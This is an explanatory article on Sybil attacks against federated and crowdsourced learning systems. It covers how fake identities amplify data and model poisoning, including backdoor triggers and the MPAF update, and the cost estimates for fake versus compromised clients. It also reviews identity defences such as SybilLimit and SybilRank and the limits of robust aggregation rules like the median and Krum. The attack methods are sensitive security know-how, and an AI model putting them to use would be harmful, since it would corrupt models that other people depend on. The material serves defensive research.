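# Sybil attacks on learning-based systems: how fake identities poison data and how they are detected

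## What a Sybil attack on a learning system is

In a Sybil attack, one adversary joins a system under many identities and passes them off as separate participants. Suppose ten hospitals help a server train a model to read chest scans. Each hospital keeps its scans, trains a copy of the model on them, and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers, which the server averages. One person with ten accounts and no patients could also send ten sets of changes, and the server would average them the same way. The server's operator never sees the scans and must judge from the ten sets of changes alone whether they came from ten hospitals or one person.

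The vocabulary comes from research on peer-to-peer networks, where computers store files and do work for one another without a central owner. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, distinguished entities from identities. An entity is a real person, device or organisation. An identity is what represents an entity to the rest of the system, such as an account or a cryptographic key, and it persists across messages. An honest entity presents one identity, while a dishonest one may add any number of counterfeits. A Sybil, or Sybil identity, is one of several identities that a single adversary presents as separate participants. Douceur credited Brian Zill with suggesting the name, which comes from *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder.

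Douceur argued that Sybil attacks are always possible under realistic conditions unless a central authority vouches for identities. His concern was redundancy. A network that keeps a file on five computers survives the failure of one, unless all five are the same machine. A learning system also relies on having many participants, though more loosely. A bad copy of a file stands out because copies should be identical, but updates from ten hospitals should differ because their patients differ, and there is no correct update to compare them with. Most of the system's evidence comes from what participants submit, so an adversary who multiplies identities adds to that evidence.

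### What participants submit and how the system combines it

The raw material varies. Phones in a crowdsourced sensing project send readings, such as noise levels. Cars broadcast messages with their position and speed. Customers leave ratings. Hospitals in the example above send model updates. Every one of these systems needs an aggregation rule, the formula that combines many submissions into one estimate or one model update. In the notation of Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, clients 1 to $n$ submit $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and the server computes

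$$g = AR(g_1, g_2, \dots, g_n).$$

$AR$ can be a plain average, a majority vote or a median. If four phones report 60, 61, 61 and 62 decibels and a fifth reports 96, the average is 68 and the median is 61. Rules like the median, which limit the effect of a minority of bad submissions, are called robust aggregation. This means a minority of identities, because the formula takes a list of submissions without tracking which entity sent each one, so an entity with three identities appears in the list three times.

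Federated learning is the setting of the hospital example: clients keep their data and send only model updates to a server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google with phones in mind. Training goes in rounds. The server sends the current global model, a long list of parameters $w_t$, to a random selection of clients. Client $k$ trains that model further on its own data and returns the difference $\Delta_k$ between the model it ends with and the one it received. The server then adds a weighted average of the differences to the global model, and the next round begins:

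$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total. A hospital with 3,000 scans gets three times the weight of one with 1,000. But the scans never leave the hospital, so the server has to rely on the $n_k$ that the client reports. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) points out that a client can inflate this number by generating more data or cloning the data it has. An adversary can therefore gain weight by exaggerating one client's data or by adding clients. Added clients are harder to notice, because ten new hospitals with a thousand scans each look like ordinary growth, while a single hospital that reports a million scans looks odd.

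### Poisoning

Data poisoning means submitting false or mislabelled data so that a system learns something wrong. For example, a client might label all its images of handwritten 1s as 7s, then train on them exactly as the protocol specifies. Model poisoning means submitting false model updates instead. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) describes about the simplest method. The adversary picks a randomly initialised model $w'$, which does little better than guessing, and each of its clients sends $\lambda(w' - w_t)$, where $w_t$ is the current global model and $\lambda$ is a large number. This update points from the current model towards $w'$, and computing it requires no training data.

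In federated learning, data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because bad data reaches the server only as an altered update (*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, 2019). Bad data probably can't produce every update that an adversary might want to write by hand. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Training follows gradients, the slopes that show how the output changes with each input, and the gradient of $\max(x, y)$ with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. Training on invented data can therefore yield only a 0 or a 1 at that spot, while a client that writes its own update can put 500 there. In sensing projects and on rating sites, participants submit data directly, so only data poisoning arises.

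Attacks also differ in their goals. Targeted poisoning causes a specific error that the attacker chose. In an example from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird", so the trained model classifies any green car with the mark as a bird. A hidden trigger like this is usually called a backdoor. Untargeted poisoning lowers accuracy in general, as when a phone keyboard gets slightly worse at predicting every next word. Some attacks are hard to classify as either, such as one that spoils the model for everyone except a small group of clients. Untargeted damage can also go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that a provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never find out that it could have reached 85%.

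Researchers disagree about where Sybils belong in this scheme. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) lists Sybil-based poisoning as a third type, alongside data poisoning and model poisoning. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) say in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* that a Sybil attack is not specifically a poisoning attack, though it can amplify one. The second description is more useful because fake identities determine how many submissions an adversary can make, while poisoning concerns their content. An adversary can therefore combine Sybils with either kind of poisoning or with neither.

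### What the adversary controls, sees, pays and wants

A threat model describes what an attacker can do, what it knows and what it wants. In a Sybil attack, one adversary controls everything its own identities submit. It does not control the server, and it cannot touch the data or updates of honest participants. In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh also assume that there is no account verification or that the adversary can get past it.

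Within those limits, the adversary can choose how its Sybils behave, and Fung and colleagues classify the options by data, coordination and turnover. "Clones" all train on the same dataset, "act-alikes" train on different ones, and "clowns" have no dataset and send synthetic updates. Sybils may act without contact, synchronise occasionally as a "swarm", or synchronise every round as "puppets". "Remainers" stay in the system and can build up a reputation with the server, while "churners" leave and rejoin so that the server cannot link one session to the next.

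The server sends the global model to every client it selects, including Sybils. By comparing the models from consecutive rounds, the adversary can see the combined effect of all the updates, but not the update of any one honest client. Cao and Gong assume that the adversary knows only these models, and not the aggregation rule or the global learning rate, which sets how far the server moves the model in each round.

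Fung and colleagues conclude that extra Sybils give an adversary more influence but no more information, since each receives the same snapshot of the model. That holds when the server sends the model to every client, but large deployments send it to only a sample in each round. If a server picks 100 phones out of a million per round, each phone is picked about once in 10,000 rounds, while an adversary with 10,000 Sybils will have about one picked per round on average. So in a large system, extra identities also let the adversary observe the model regularly as it trains.

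The difficulty of creating a fake identity depends on the system. For a phone app it can be very easy. Cao and Gong note that free Android emulators can run many simulated phones on a single computer, with the attacker in full control of each. Infiltrating the group of ten hospitals is much harder, because an attacker would have to fake at least one hospital. Federations of organisations have at most about a hundred members, and Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely to be a major risk there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. However, each member of a small federation has a lot of influence on the model, so one malicious client that would have almost no effect among a million phones can do enormous damage among ten hospitals.

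Motives are mostly commercial or criminal. A company may want to make a rival's product slightly worse overall. A fraudster may want one kind of transaction to pass a fraud filter, or one kind of message to pass a spam filter, while leaving the rest of the model alone to avoid being noticed. Adversaries can also use Sybils for purposes other than poisoning, such as obtaining a finished model without contributing to it, inferring what private data other clients hold, or prolonging training to waste everyone's computing time.

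### Others who can look like Sybils

Suppose ten similar and suspicious submissions arrive. Sybils are one explanation among several.

| Who is behind them | Real participants | Who decides what they submit |
|---|---|---|
| Sybils | None beyond the adversary | The adversary |
| Compromised clients | Ten | The adversary, who has taken them over |
| Independent bad actors | Ten | Each for itself, with no common plan |
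| Honest participants who agree | Ten | Each for itself, truthfully |

Real cases do not always fit one row. Ten shopkeepers who agree to give an eleventh bad ratings are ten entities with a common plan. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats this as collusion, which it describes as strongly related to Sybil attacks. The ratings may look just like the work of one person with ten accounts, even though every shopkeeper is who they claim to be. Fung and colleagues also allow for several adversaries running Sybils at the same time without knowing of each other. The fake identities then form separate groups, which may push the system toward different results.

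Honest participants often send similar data too, which makes Sybils harder to identify. Drivers in the same traffic jam report the same low speed, and hospitals with similar patients may send similar updates. Wrongly treating an honest participant as a Sybil is called a false positive. An operator who makes this mistake with the drivers and discards their reports also loses accurate data.

It is less settled whether compromised clients count as Sybils. Fung and colleagues include both accounts the adversary creates and honest accounts it takes over, which makes sense if the only concern is what arrives at the server. Limiting the term to made-up identities is better for judging how likely an attack is, because the number of clients an adversary can make up is very different from the number it can take over.

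### Fake clients and compromised clients

A fake client is one that the attacker creates, while a compromised client is a real participant that the attacker has taken over. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) found that one group of poisoning papers assumes that the adversary compromises less than 1% of clients, while another assumes that it injects fake clients amounting to more than 10%.

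Cost limits how many clients an attacker can control in practice. Some well-known attacks on federated learning assume that the adversary has compromised a quarter of all clients. For Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, Shejwalkar and colleagues calculate that this would mean 250 million phones. Buying them at the quoted price of $25 each would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker could instead rent or build a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, but would then have to keep it hidden from anti-malware services while the target app keeps changing. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The limit is lower for model poisoning because the attacker has to break into the device's software, while data poisoning only requires putting bad data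 on the device.

Mozaffari and colleagues compare the cost of compromised and fake clients by assuming that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred already runs the target app and so holds real data. An attacker who wants 100 compromised clients must then buy 10,000 devices for $10,000, while 100 fake clients need only 100 devices and cost $100. These figures are illustrative, and the hundredfold difference follows directly from the one-in-a-hundred assumption. If half of all devices ran the app, the difference would be only twofold.

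Researchers disagree about how reassuring the low limits are. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system already keeps Sybils out by other means, and argue that a provider with millions of fake accounts should improve its security checks before deploying federated learning. Cao and Gong object that a limit on how many phones an attacker can hijack doesn't restrict how many fake ones it can create. The two positions are about different systems. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that injecting fakes on a large scale will not work against applications such as Gboard and Apple's Siri, but think that applications built on third-party software may well be vulnerable to it.

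Compromised clients, however, give the attacker more knowledge than fake ones. A compromised client comes with its owner's data, so the attacker can train on it, learn what an honest update looks like, and craft a harmful one that stays close. A fake client has no such data. Mozaffari and colleagues describe a "hybrid" adversary that compromises a few real clients, trains a generative model on their data, and gives the synthetic examples to many fake clients. At their assumed prices, 3 compromised clients and 97 fake ones cost $300, which covers 300 devices, of which 3 have the app and 97 others can serve as fakes. If public data resembles what the real clients hold, the adversary doesn't need to compromise any of them.

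## How classic Sybil defence works and what it leaves unchecked

Classic Sybil defence tries to ensure that every identity in a system belongs to a different entity. Douceur proved that this is very hard without a central authority, and his proofs explain much of what later defences try to do.

### Douceur's four lemmas

The model's assumptions favour the defender. Entities send messages into a shared channel that nobody can jam, and every message reaches every honest entity within a fixed time. Entities can use public-key cryptography, so an attacker cannot steal someone else's identity. But an entity cannot see who is behind a message, because Douceur leaves out direct physical links between machines, which would show that a separate machine was at the other end.

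An honest entity can learn about an identity by asking a trusted authority, by testing the identity itself, or by relying on identities it has already accepted. Without an authority or an accepted identity to vouch for them, two identities can prove they are separate entities only by doing something one entity could not do alone. In practice, both must simultaneously spend a limited resource, such as computing time.

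By Lemma 1, an attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest honest entity can present $\rho$ identities. The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest entity to pass, so passing it $\rho$ times takes at most $\rho$ times that entity's resources, which the attacker has. Suppose the weakest participant has an old phone that needs a minute to solve a test puzzle, and the attacker has a server 50 times as fast. The server can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and present 50 identities. If there are 100 honest participants, the attacker holds a third of all identities. A harder puzzle would not help, because it would shut out the old phone first.

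Lemma 2 covers tests that take place at different times. Even the weakest attacker can then present any number of identities, because it can pass the test for one identity and reuse the same resources for the next. The old phone, for example, could add 60 identities an hour.

Vouching makes things worse. By Lemma 3, if an entity accepts any newcomer that $q$ accepted identities vouch for, a group of $f$ attackers can present unlimited identities when $f$ is at least $q$, or when the group has the combined resources of $q + f$ minimal entities. The extra $f$ is needed because each attacker may have some resources left over that are too small to pass another test. Once the group has $q$ accepted identities, they can vouch for any number of others. The server with 50 identities could get past any rule that required 50 vouchers or fewer.

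Lemma 4 shows that an attacker with minimal resources can exploit vouching if honest entities run their tests at different times. The attacker divides the honest entities into groups of $q$ and presents a different identity to each group, finishing one group's tests before starting the next. Each identity is then vouched for by $q$ honest entities. With 100 honest entities and $q = 5$, an attacker using one old phone can obtain 20 identities. A system that tolerates a third of its identities being bad could then tolerate only one bad entity in sixty.

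To avoid the weaknesses described in all four lemmas, a system would need participants with nearly equal resources, tests that everyone runs at the same moment, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are attackers. Douceur concluded that no large system could meet these conditions. A federated learning system on phones fails the first two, since phones differ widely in speed and people install apps at different times.

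### Three ways to test resources

Douceur described a test for each of three resources. To test communication, an entity broadcasts a request for identities and accepts only the replies that arrive within a short interval. An attacker with an ordinary connection can send only a limited number of replies in that time.

To test storage, the entity sends each identity a large block of random data, which cannot be compressed, and keeps a few excerpts. It later asks for those excerpts to check that every identity still holds its block. This test can overcome the problem in Lemma 2, because the entity can keep asking for new excerpts, which stops an attacker from reusing the disk space. But the test has to fill most of a participant's disk, which leaves little room for anything else. Douceur suggested using data that the system needs to store anyway, encrypted differently for each identity.

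To test computation, the entity sends a random number $y$ and asks for two values $x$ and $z$ such that

$$\text{the last } n \text{ bits of } \mathrm{hash}(x \,|\, y \,|\, z) \text{ are all zero,}$$

where the bar means joining the values end to end. A hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random, so the only way to solve the puzzle is to keep trying values. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, while checking an answer takes a single hash. The puzzle has room for a value on each side of $y$ so that an honest participant who receives puzzles from many testers can join them into one long string and solve them together. An attacker could try the same trick for several Sybils, but the tester would notice that their solutions were the same string.

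### Authorities and entry costs

The simplest way around the lemmas is to have an authority, such as a certification company that can check documents and sign one key per organisation. Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. Douceur's example is a storage network that names each computer partly by its internet address, and so depends on the bodies that hand out addresses. He warned that a change elsewhere can remove such a system's protection. For instance, a privacy proposal for the newer IPv6 addresses would have removed much of the central allocation that the storage network relied on.

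Ten hospitals can easily verify one another's identities. This is harder for an open service, because tying accounts to people means asking for private information such as credit card numbers, as Yu pointed out in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (2011). Cryptographic credentials can reduce how much participants must reveal, and researchers have tested them in federated learning.

A service that doesn't want to check documents can instead require effort or resources for each identity. Yu thought the usual methods deter only casual attackers. Solving a thousand CAPTCHAs, the picture or text puzzles meant for humans, cost a few dollars at the time. Allowing one account per internet address locks out honest people who share an address, and an attacker may control a whole block of addresses. Computational puzzles are subject to the limits in Lemmas 1 and 2. Ready-made accounts are also cheap.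 *Thank You For Being A Friend* (2017), by Koll, Schwarzmaier and colleagues, quoted prices of 2 to 10 cents each, or $20 to $100 per thousand.

### Social graphs and random walks

Another approach relies on the difficulty of getting honest people to trust fake identities. It uses a graph in which each point is an identity and each link is a relationship of trust. An attacker can create any number of Sybils and link them to each other freely, but a link between a Sybil and an honest participant, called an attack edge, requires an honest person's agreement. If honest people rarely agree, even a large group of Sybils will have few links to the rest of the graph. Links can also be based on physical proximity, as in a graph that researchers built for the navigation app Waze by linking phones that had been close to each other.

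A defence can find this narrow connection using random walks. A random walk starts at one person and, at each step, moves to a randomly chosen neighbour of the current person. If $n$ honest people have $g$ attack edges in total, a walk of $l$ steps from a random honest person crosses an attack edge with probability at most $gl/n$. With a million honest people, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, that is 2%. Short walks from honest people therefore nearly always stay among honest people.

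The walk also has to be long enough to reach every honest person. A graph's mixing time is the number of steps after which a walk's position barely depends on where it started. A graph is fast mixing if this number grows only with the logarithm of its size, so a few dozen steps are enough even for a million people. Graph defences also need at least one person known to be honest, because finding the narrow connection doesn't reveal which side of it is honest.

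SybilGuard (2006) was the first defence of this kind. *SybilLimit* (2008), by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, explains how it works and improves on it. SybilGuard uses a kind of walk called a random route. Each person decides in advance which exit goes with which entrance so that, for example, everything arriving from neighbour A leaves towards neighbour C. Two routes that enter the same link in the same direction therefore merge and never separate.

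In SybilGuard, each participant sends one route of about $\sqrt{n}\log n$ steps through the graph and registers a key along it. An honest participant accepts a stranger if their routes cross and the stranger's key is registered where they meet. Two honest routes of this length will very probably cross, by the same reasoning as the birthday paradox. A Sybil's route can reach the honest part of the graph only through an attack edge, and all routes that use the same attack edge merge there. The merged routes differ only in how many steps they have left, so there are fewer distinct routes per attack edge than steps in a route. Since each distinct route can register only one key, SybilGuard accepts at most on the order of $\sqrt{n}\log n$ Sybils per attack edge. In a simulated network of a million people, this limit was about 2,000 Sybils per attack edge, and the guarantee no longer held above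 roughly 15,000 attack edges.

SybilLimit replaces the single long route with many short ones. Each participant sends out about $\sqrt{m}$ routes of about $\log n$ steps each, where $m$ is the number of links between honest people. A participant accepts a stranger if one of the participant's routes and one of the stranger's end on the same link. Short routes give an attacker far fewer places to register keys. Some of an honest participant's routes will still reach Sybils, so SybilLimit also caps how many strangers the participant can accept through each final link. This lowers the bound to the order of $\log n$ Sybils per attack edge, or about 10 in the same simulated network. To outnumber the million honest people, an adversary would need nearly 100,000 friendships with them, compared with 500 under SybilGuard.

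Methods that rely on mixing time alone can't improve much on this. An adversary can always add a few Sybils per attack edge without noticeably slowing the graph's mixing, and these methods can't find them.

### SybilRank at Tuenti

SybilGuard and SybilLimit let participants judge one another without a central operator. A social network company already has the whole graph, so it can do something simpler. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), designed SybilRank for this case. The operator picks some accounts that staff have checked, called seeds, and divides a fixed amount of trust among them. In each step every account splits its trust evenly among its friends:

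$$T^{(i)}(v) = \sum_{(u,v) \in E} \frac{T^{(i-1)}(u)}{\deg(u)}$$

Here $T^{(i)}(v)$ is the trust of account $v$ after $i$ steps, $E$ is the set of friendships, and $\deg(u)$ is the number of friends that $u$ has. After enough steps, each account's trust would be proportional to its number of friends, so a Sybil would have as much trust as an honest account with the same number of friends. SybilRank stops after about $\log n$ steps, when trust has spread through the honest part of the graph but little has leaked across the attack edges. It then ranks accounts by their trust divided by their number of friends.

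Cao and colleagues give an example with five honest accounts and four Sybils, in which 648 units of trust start on two of the honest accounts. After four steps, the honest accounts hold 550 units and the Sybils 98. After more than fifty steps, every account with three friends has 81 units and every account with two has 54, whether honest or Sybil. If attack edges are placed at random in a fast-mixing network, the number of Sybils that rank above honest users is of the order of $\log n$ per attack edge.

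Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the complete friendship graph of Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. Tuenti had 14 employees who reviewed accounts reported by users, and only about 5% of those accounts were fake. All 2,000 accounts that the team checked at the bottom of SybilRank's list were fake. The team then sampled 100 accounts from each block of 50,000. About 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake, but the share dropped abruptly above that point, to about 50% and then to 10%. Cao and colleagues estimated that staff using SybilRank could find about 180,000 fakes in 570 hours, compared with 10,300 hours using reports from users.

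These figures show what share of the suspects were fake, but not how many fakes SybilRank missed. Cao and colleagues estimated that number but could not publish it because Tuenti's data was confidential. They also did not recommend automatic suspension. SybilRank produced a queue for human inspectors, and real accounts with few connections could still rank near the bottom.

### Do real networks fit the assumption?

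Graph defences assume that attack edges are rare and that honest users form one well-connected region. Researchers who studied real networks found evidence against both assumptions.

The strongest evidence on attack edges came from Renren, a Chinese social network. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* examined 650,000 Sybils there and found that they did not form tight-knit communities. Most of the detected Sybils had no links to other Sybils and befriended real users directly. *SoK*, a 2013 paper by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, simulated this kind of attack on a Facebook graph against five defences. It measured how often each defence ranked a random honest user above a random Sybil, where guessing would score 0.5. All five scored below that, from 0.34 to 0.49, with SybilGuard at 0.44 and SybilLimit at 0.45.

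Limiting the number of Sybils admitted per attack edge (a link between a Sybil and an honest user) offers little protection when every Sybil has its own. *On the State of OSN-based Sybil Defenses* (Koll, Li and colleagues, 2014) found that SybilLimit admitted virtually every Sybil that had a single attack edge, and noted that SybilLimit's guarantee allows this. The paper cited experiments in which users accepted between 26% and 90% of attackers' friend requests.

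SybilRank did not do much better. *On the Effectiveness of Sybil Defenses based on Online Social Networks*, a related poster by Koll, Fu and colleagues, reported that a Sybil with two randomly placed attack edges outranks about 30% of honest users. If the Sybil gets closer to a trusted seed, one attack edge is enough, and excluding every Sybil would mean excluding 85% of honest users. That is a harsh standard for a tool that only orders accounts for inspection. But at Tuenti's size, 30% of users would be more than 3 million accounts, all of which inspectors would have to check before reaching such a Sybil.

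Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues pointed out in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* (2012) that many real networks consist of close communities with few links between them. A user in one community may then be unable to distinguish another honest community from a cluster of Sybils. SybilLimit's designers had dealt with slow mixing by removing everyone with fewer than five links. Alvisi and colleagues found that doing this to a graph of Wikipedia editors removed more than 85% of them.

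### Replies and repairs

Yu had already answered some of these objections in 2011. He argued that SybilLimit was meant for relationships in which two people have exchanged a secret key in person or through another separate channel, not for Facebook, where accepting a stranger is easy. An operator could approximate a graph of such relationships by keeping only the links between people who chat often or make video calls. Yu also explained that removing people with few links was meant as an entry requirement. Newcomers should find five contacts, and until then can rely on the judgement of someone they trust. These replies are fair for a small backup network among friends, but less helpful for an app with millions of users who have never met and have no reason to exchange keys.

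Yu also argued that SybilLimit withstands attackers who gather their attack edges around one chosen person. They can fool that person, but they cannot surround everyone at once, and each SybilLimit participant judges strangers independently. This argument does not apply to a company that ranks all its users from a few seeds, since an attacker who gets close to those seeds can affect everyone's ranking.

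In response to the Renren findings, Cao and colleagues said that Tuenti was different because users could join only by invitation. Every fake therefore had at least one link to whoever invited it, and the fakes did form dense clusters. Both accounts are probably right about their own networks, so a graph defence that works on one platform may fail on another with different rules for joining.

Alvisi and colleagues proposed two fixes. The first is to let each honest user list trustworthy people nearby in the network, instead of classifying the whole network. This requires only the user's own community to be well connected. The second is to combine graph methods with simple checks of behaviour. On Renren, a rule flagged users whose friend requests succeeded less than half the time and whose friends rarely knew each other. It caught more than 98% of Sybils and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5%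 of honest users.

Such a rule can push attackers back towards the pattern that graph methods detect. Suppose honest users accept one friend request in ten. A Sybil that sends them ten requests gets one attack edge, and needs eight acceptances from fellow Sybils to raise its acceptance rate to half (9 of 18). It has eight links to other Sybils for each link to an honest user, so the Sybils are again only narrowly connected to honest users. Alvisi and colleagues admitted that a slightly smarter attacker could get past both checks by befriending its own Sybils, but that also makes the Sybils easier to find in the graph.

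Later systems built user behaviour into the graph. *Íntegro* (2015) predicts which real users are likely to accept fake friends and lets less trust flow through their links. At Tuenti it achieved up to ten times SybilRank's precision. Two years later, Koll and colleagues tested Íntegro and two similar systems, VoteTrust and SybilFrame, in simulation. Their attacker sent requests at random until someone accepted, then approached that person's friends, who are more likely to accept a request from someone with friends in common. A real adversary could easily try this. Íntegro and SybilFrame gave Sybils and honest users similar ranks. VoteTrust, which uses rejected requests, did best, but catching every Sybil would still have meant wrongly flagging about 30% of honest users. Koll and colleagues did not have the original systems' training data and simulated their classifiers using published error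 rates, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### From identities to submissions

In a network of a million honest people with 1,000 attack edges, SybilLimit would accept about 10,000 Sybils, or 1% of all identities, even if it worked as promised. The protocols it was meant to protect can often tolerate bad participants up to a third of the total, but 1% may be too many for a learning system. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker who poisons data through hijacked devices could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients, a tenth of the share SybilLimit would accept. How much damage 1% can do depends on the aggregation rule, which identity checks do not examine.

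Even a perfect identity check would only establish who is taking part, so it would correctly accept a hospital that mislabels its scans, a hijacked phone with a real owner and the ten colluding shopkeepers.

Some graph systems have moved partway towards limiting influence, an approach Viswanath and colleagues call Sybil tolerance. These systems try to ensure that extra identities bring no extra influence, without labelling anyone as a Sybil. Ostra, for example, puts a limited amount of credit on each friendship and uses it up when recipients mark messages as spam. All of an attacker's Sybils must send messages through the same few attack edges, so they share the same credit. However, honest users who depend on those edges can be blocked too.

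Behavioural detection uses what identities submit, and when and how they submit it, to infer that one adversary may control them. It can then reduce their effect on the model. Yu and colleagues objected that watching behaviour is often insufficient, because Sybils can behave well at first and attack later. Honest participants may also resemble each other, like drivers in the same traffic jam.

| | Classic defence | Behavioural detection |
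|---|---|---|
| Question | Do these identities belong to distinct entities? | Do these submissions look jointly controlled, and how far should they move the model? |
| Evidence | Certificates, resource tests, links to trusted participants | Content, timing and pattern of submissions |
| Time of decision | Usually at admission; SybilRank also reviews existing accounts | During use, often in every training round |
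| Response | Refuse or suspend the identity | Usually give its submissions less weight, sometimes discard them |
| Attacker's cost | Documents, hardware or friendships for each identity | Making Sybils look independent while they push towards the same result |
| Typical failure | Accepts a real participant who submits poisoned data | Misses Sybils that vary their behaviour, or penalises honest participants who agree |

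## How extra identities increase the effect of poisoned data

How far a given number of Sybils can push a result depends on the aggregation rule. The plain average is the easiest to work out. Suppose $n$ honest phones report noise levels that average to the true value, and the server rejects implausible readings, so a liar can exaggerate by at most $B$ decibels. An adversary adds $s$ Sybils that all report $B$ decibels too much. Together they add $sB$ to a total that the server now divides by $n+s$, so the average rises by

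$$d = \frac{sB}{n+s}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad s = \frac{nd}{B-d}.$$

With 1,000 honest phones and $B = 10$, raising the average by 1 decibel takes 112 Sybils (1,000/9 = 111.1, rounded up). The same equation gives $s/(n+s) = d/B$, so moving the average by a tenth of the largest possible lie takes a tenth of all identities, however large the system is. The number of Sybils needed rises faster than the shift, to 1,000 for 5 decibels and 9,000 for 9 decibels. If a graph defence such as SybilLimit held Sybils to 1% of identities, they could move this average by only 0.1 decibels.

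If the server doesn't limit what each identity can report, the adversary needs only one. Among 1,000 honest phones, one dishonest phone can raise the average by 1 decibel if it reports 1,001 decibels too much. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that when a rule adds up submissions with fixed non-zero weights, one participant who knows the other submissions can force any result. (A "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way.) Sybils become useful once the server restricts what each identity can submit, because the adversary can then spread the false data across many plausible reports.

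### Median and trimmed mean

The median is the middle value of the sorted submissions. The trimmed mean is the average of the values left after removing a fixed share from each end. For a model update, the server computes either one separately for every parameter, as *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes.

When 112 Sybils report high values, the median moves from about the 500th of the 1,000 honest readings to about the 556th, whether the Sybils exaggerate by 10 decibels or 1,000. A trimmed mean that drops 20% of readings from each end can remove up to 250 Sybils, a fifth of the 1,250 identities. It still shifts a little, because it also drops the 250 lowest honest readings. If there are more Sybils than that, some of their readings remain after trimming and enter the mean at full value.

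The table shows the resulting error in decibels when the honest readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 decibels and every Sybil reports a reading 10 decibels too high.

| Sybils among 1,000 honest phones | Share of identities | Average | Trimmed mean (20% from each end) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 250 | 20% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 33% | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
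| 900 | 47% | 4.7 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,100 | 52% | 5.2 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

The median works well until the Sybils outnumber the honest phones. It then does worse than the plain average, because the adversary chooses the median's value.

A small error can be enough to disrupt training. A model improves by moving each parameter in the right direction, so an attacker may only need to change the sign of an update. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. If the system takes the median of all five values, it gets −0.1, and the parameter moves the wrong way even though the attackers are a minority.

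This happens when honest submissions vary widely relative to their average. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) derived error rates for both rules in which the attackers' contribution grows in proportion to their share of participants and shrinks as each participant holds more data. More data brings honest updates closer together only if all participants draw it from the same source. If two hospitals have different patients, their updates will still differ however many scans they have.

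Better rules can't remove the problem entirely. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measured a rule's robustness by its worst case: the squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest submissions. They showed that this number can be finite only if honest participants outnumber attackers, and that it is then at least

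$$\frac{s}{n-s}.$$

With 1,000 honest participants, the worst-case error is at least 1 standard deviation for 500 Sybils, at least 3 for 900, and about 10 for 990. The bell curve in the table gives smaller errors than the worst case, but the bound applies to any rule that uses only the list of submissions.

All these limits apply to the share of identities that are bad. In Douceur's terms, a system that tolerates a fraction $\varphi$ of bad identities tolerates only a fraction $\varphi/g$ of bad entities when each presents $g$ identities. The median's limit is one half, so it falls to 2.5% of entities if each attacker has 20 Sybils. An exact count gives a somewhat higher limit, because 50 such attackers match 1,000 honest phones and make up 4.8% of the 1,050 entities. A single attacker who can create 1,001 accounts can outnumber those phones alone.

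### Krum

The median treats each parameter separately, whereas Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates and picks one that has close neighbours. Two colluding attackers can defeat the more obvious rule of picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others.

Suppose a server chooses the submission with the smallest total squared distance to the others. Five hospitals submit 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for some parameter, and two Sybils submit 19 and 99. The average of all seven is 19, and the average is always the point with the smallest total squared distance, so the server chooses 19. The value 99 is too far from the others to be chosen, but it moves the average away from the honest hospitals' values to the other Sybil's value.

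Krum avoids this by ignoring distant submissions. With $N$ participants and at most $f$ attackers, it works as follows:

1. For each update, compute the squared distance to every other update.
2. Keep the $N - f - 2$ smallest distances and add them up. This is the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score and discard the rest.

A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. In the example, $N$ is 7 and $f$ is 2, so each score adds the squared distances to the three nearest neighbours. The hospital at 3 scores 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The Sybil at 19 scores 14² + 15² + 16² = 677, so it is not selected.

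Krum's guarantee requires $N > 2f + 2$. If the server sets $f$ to the true number of Sybils, the guarantee holds only when $s < n - 2$, which allows at most 997 Sybils alongside 1,000 honest participants. With 999 Sybils, the rule can fail completely. The same happens if four Sybils join the five hospitals from the earlier example and all submit 19. With $f = 4$, each score covers three neighbours. A Sybil's three nearest neighbours are the other Sybils, so its score is 0 and Krum returns 19.

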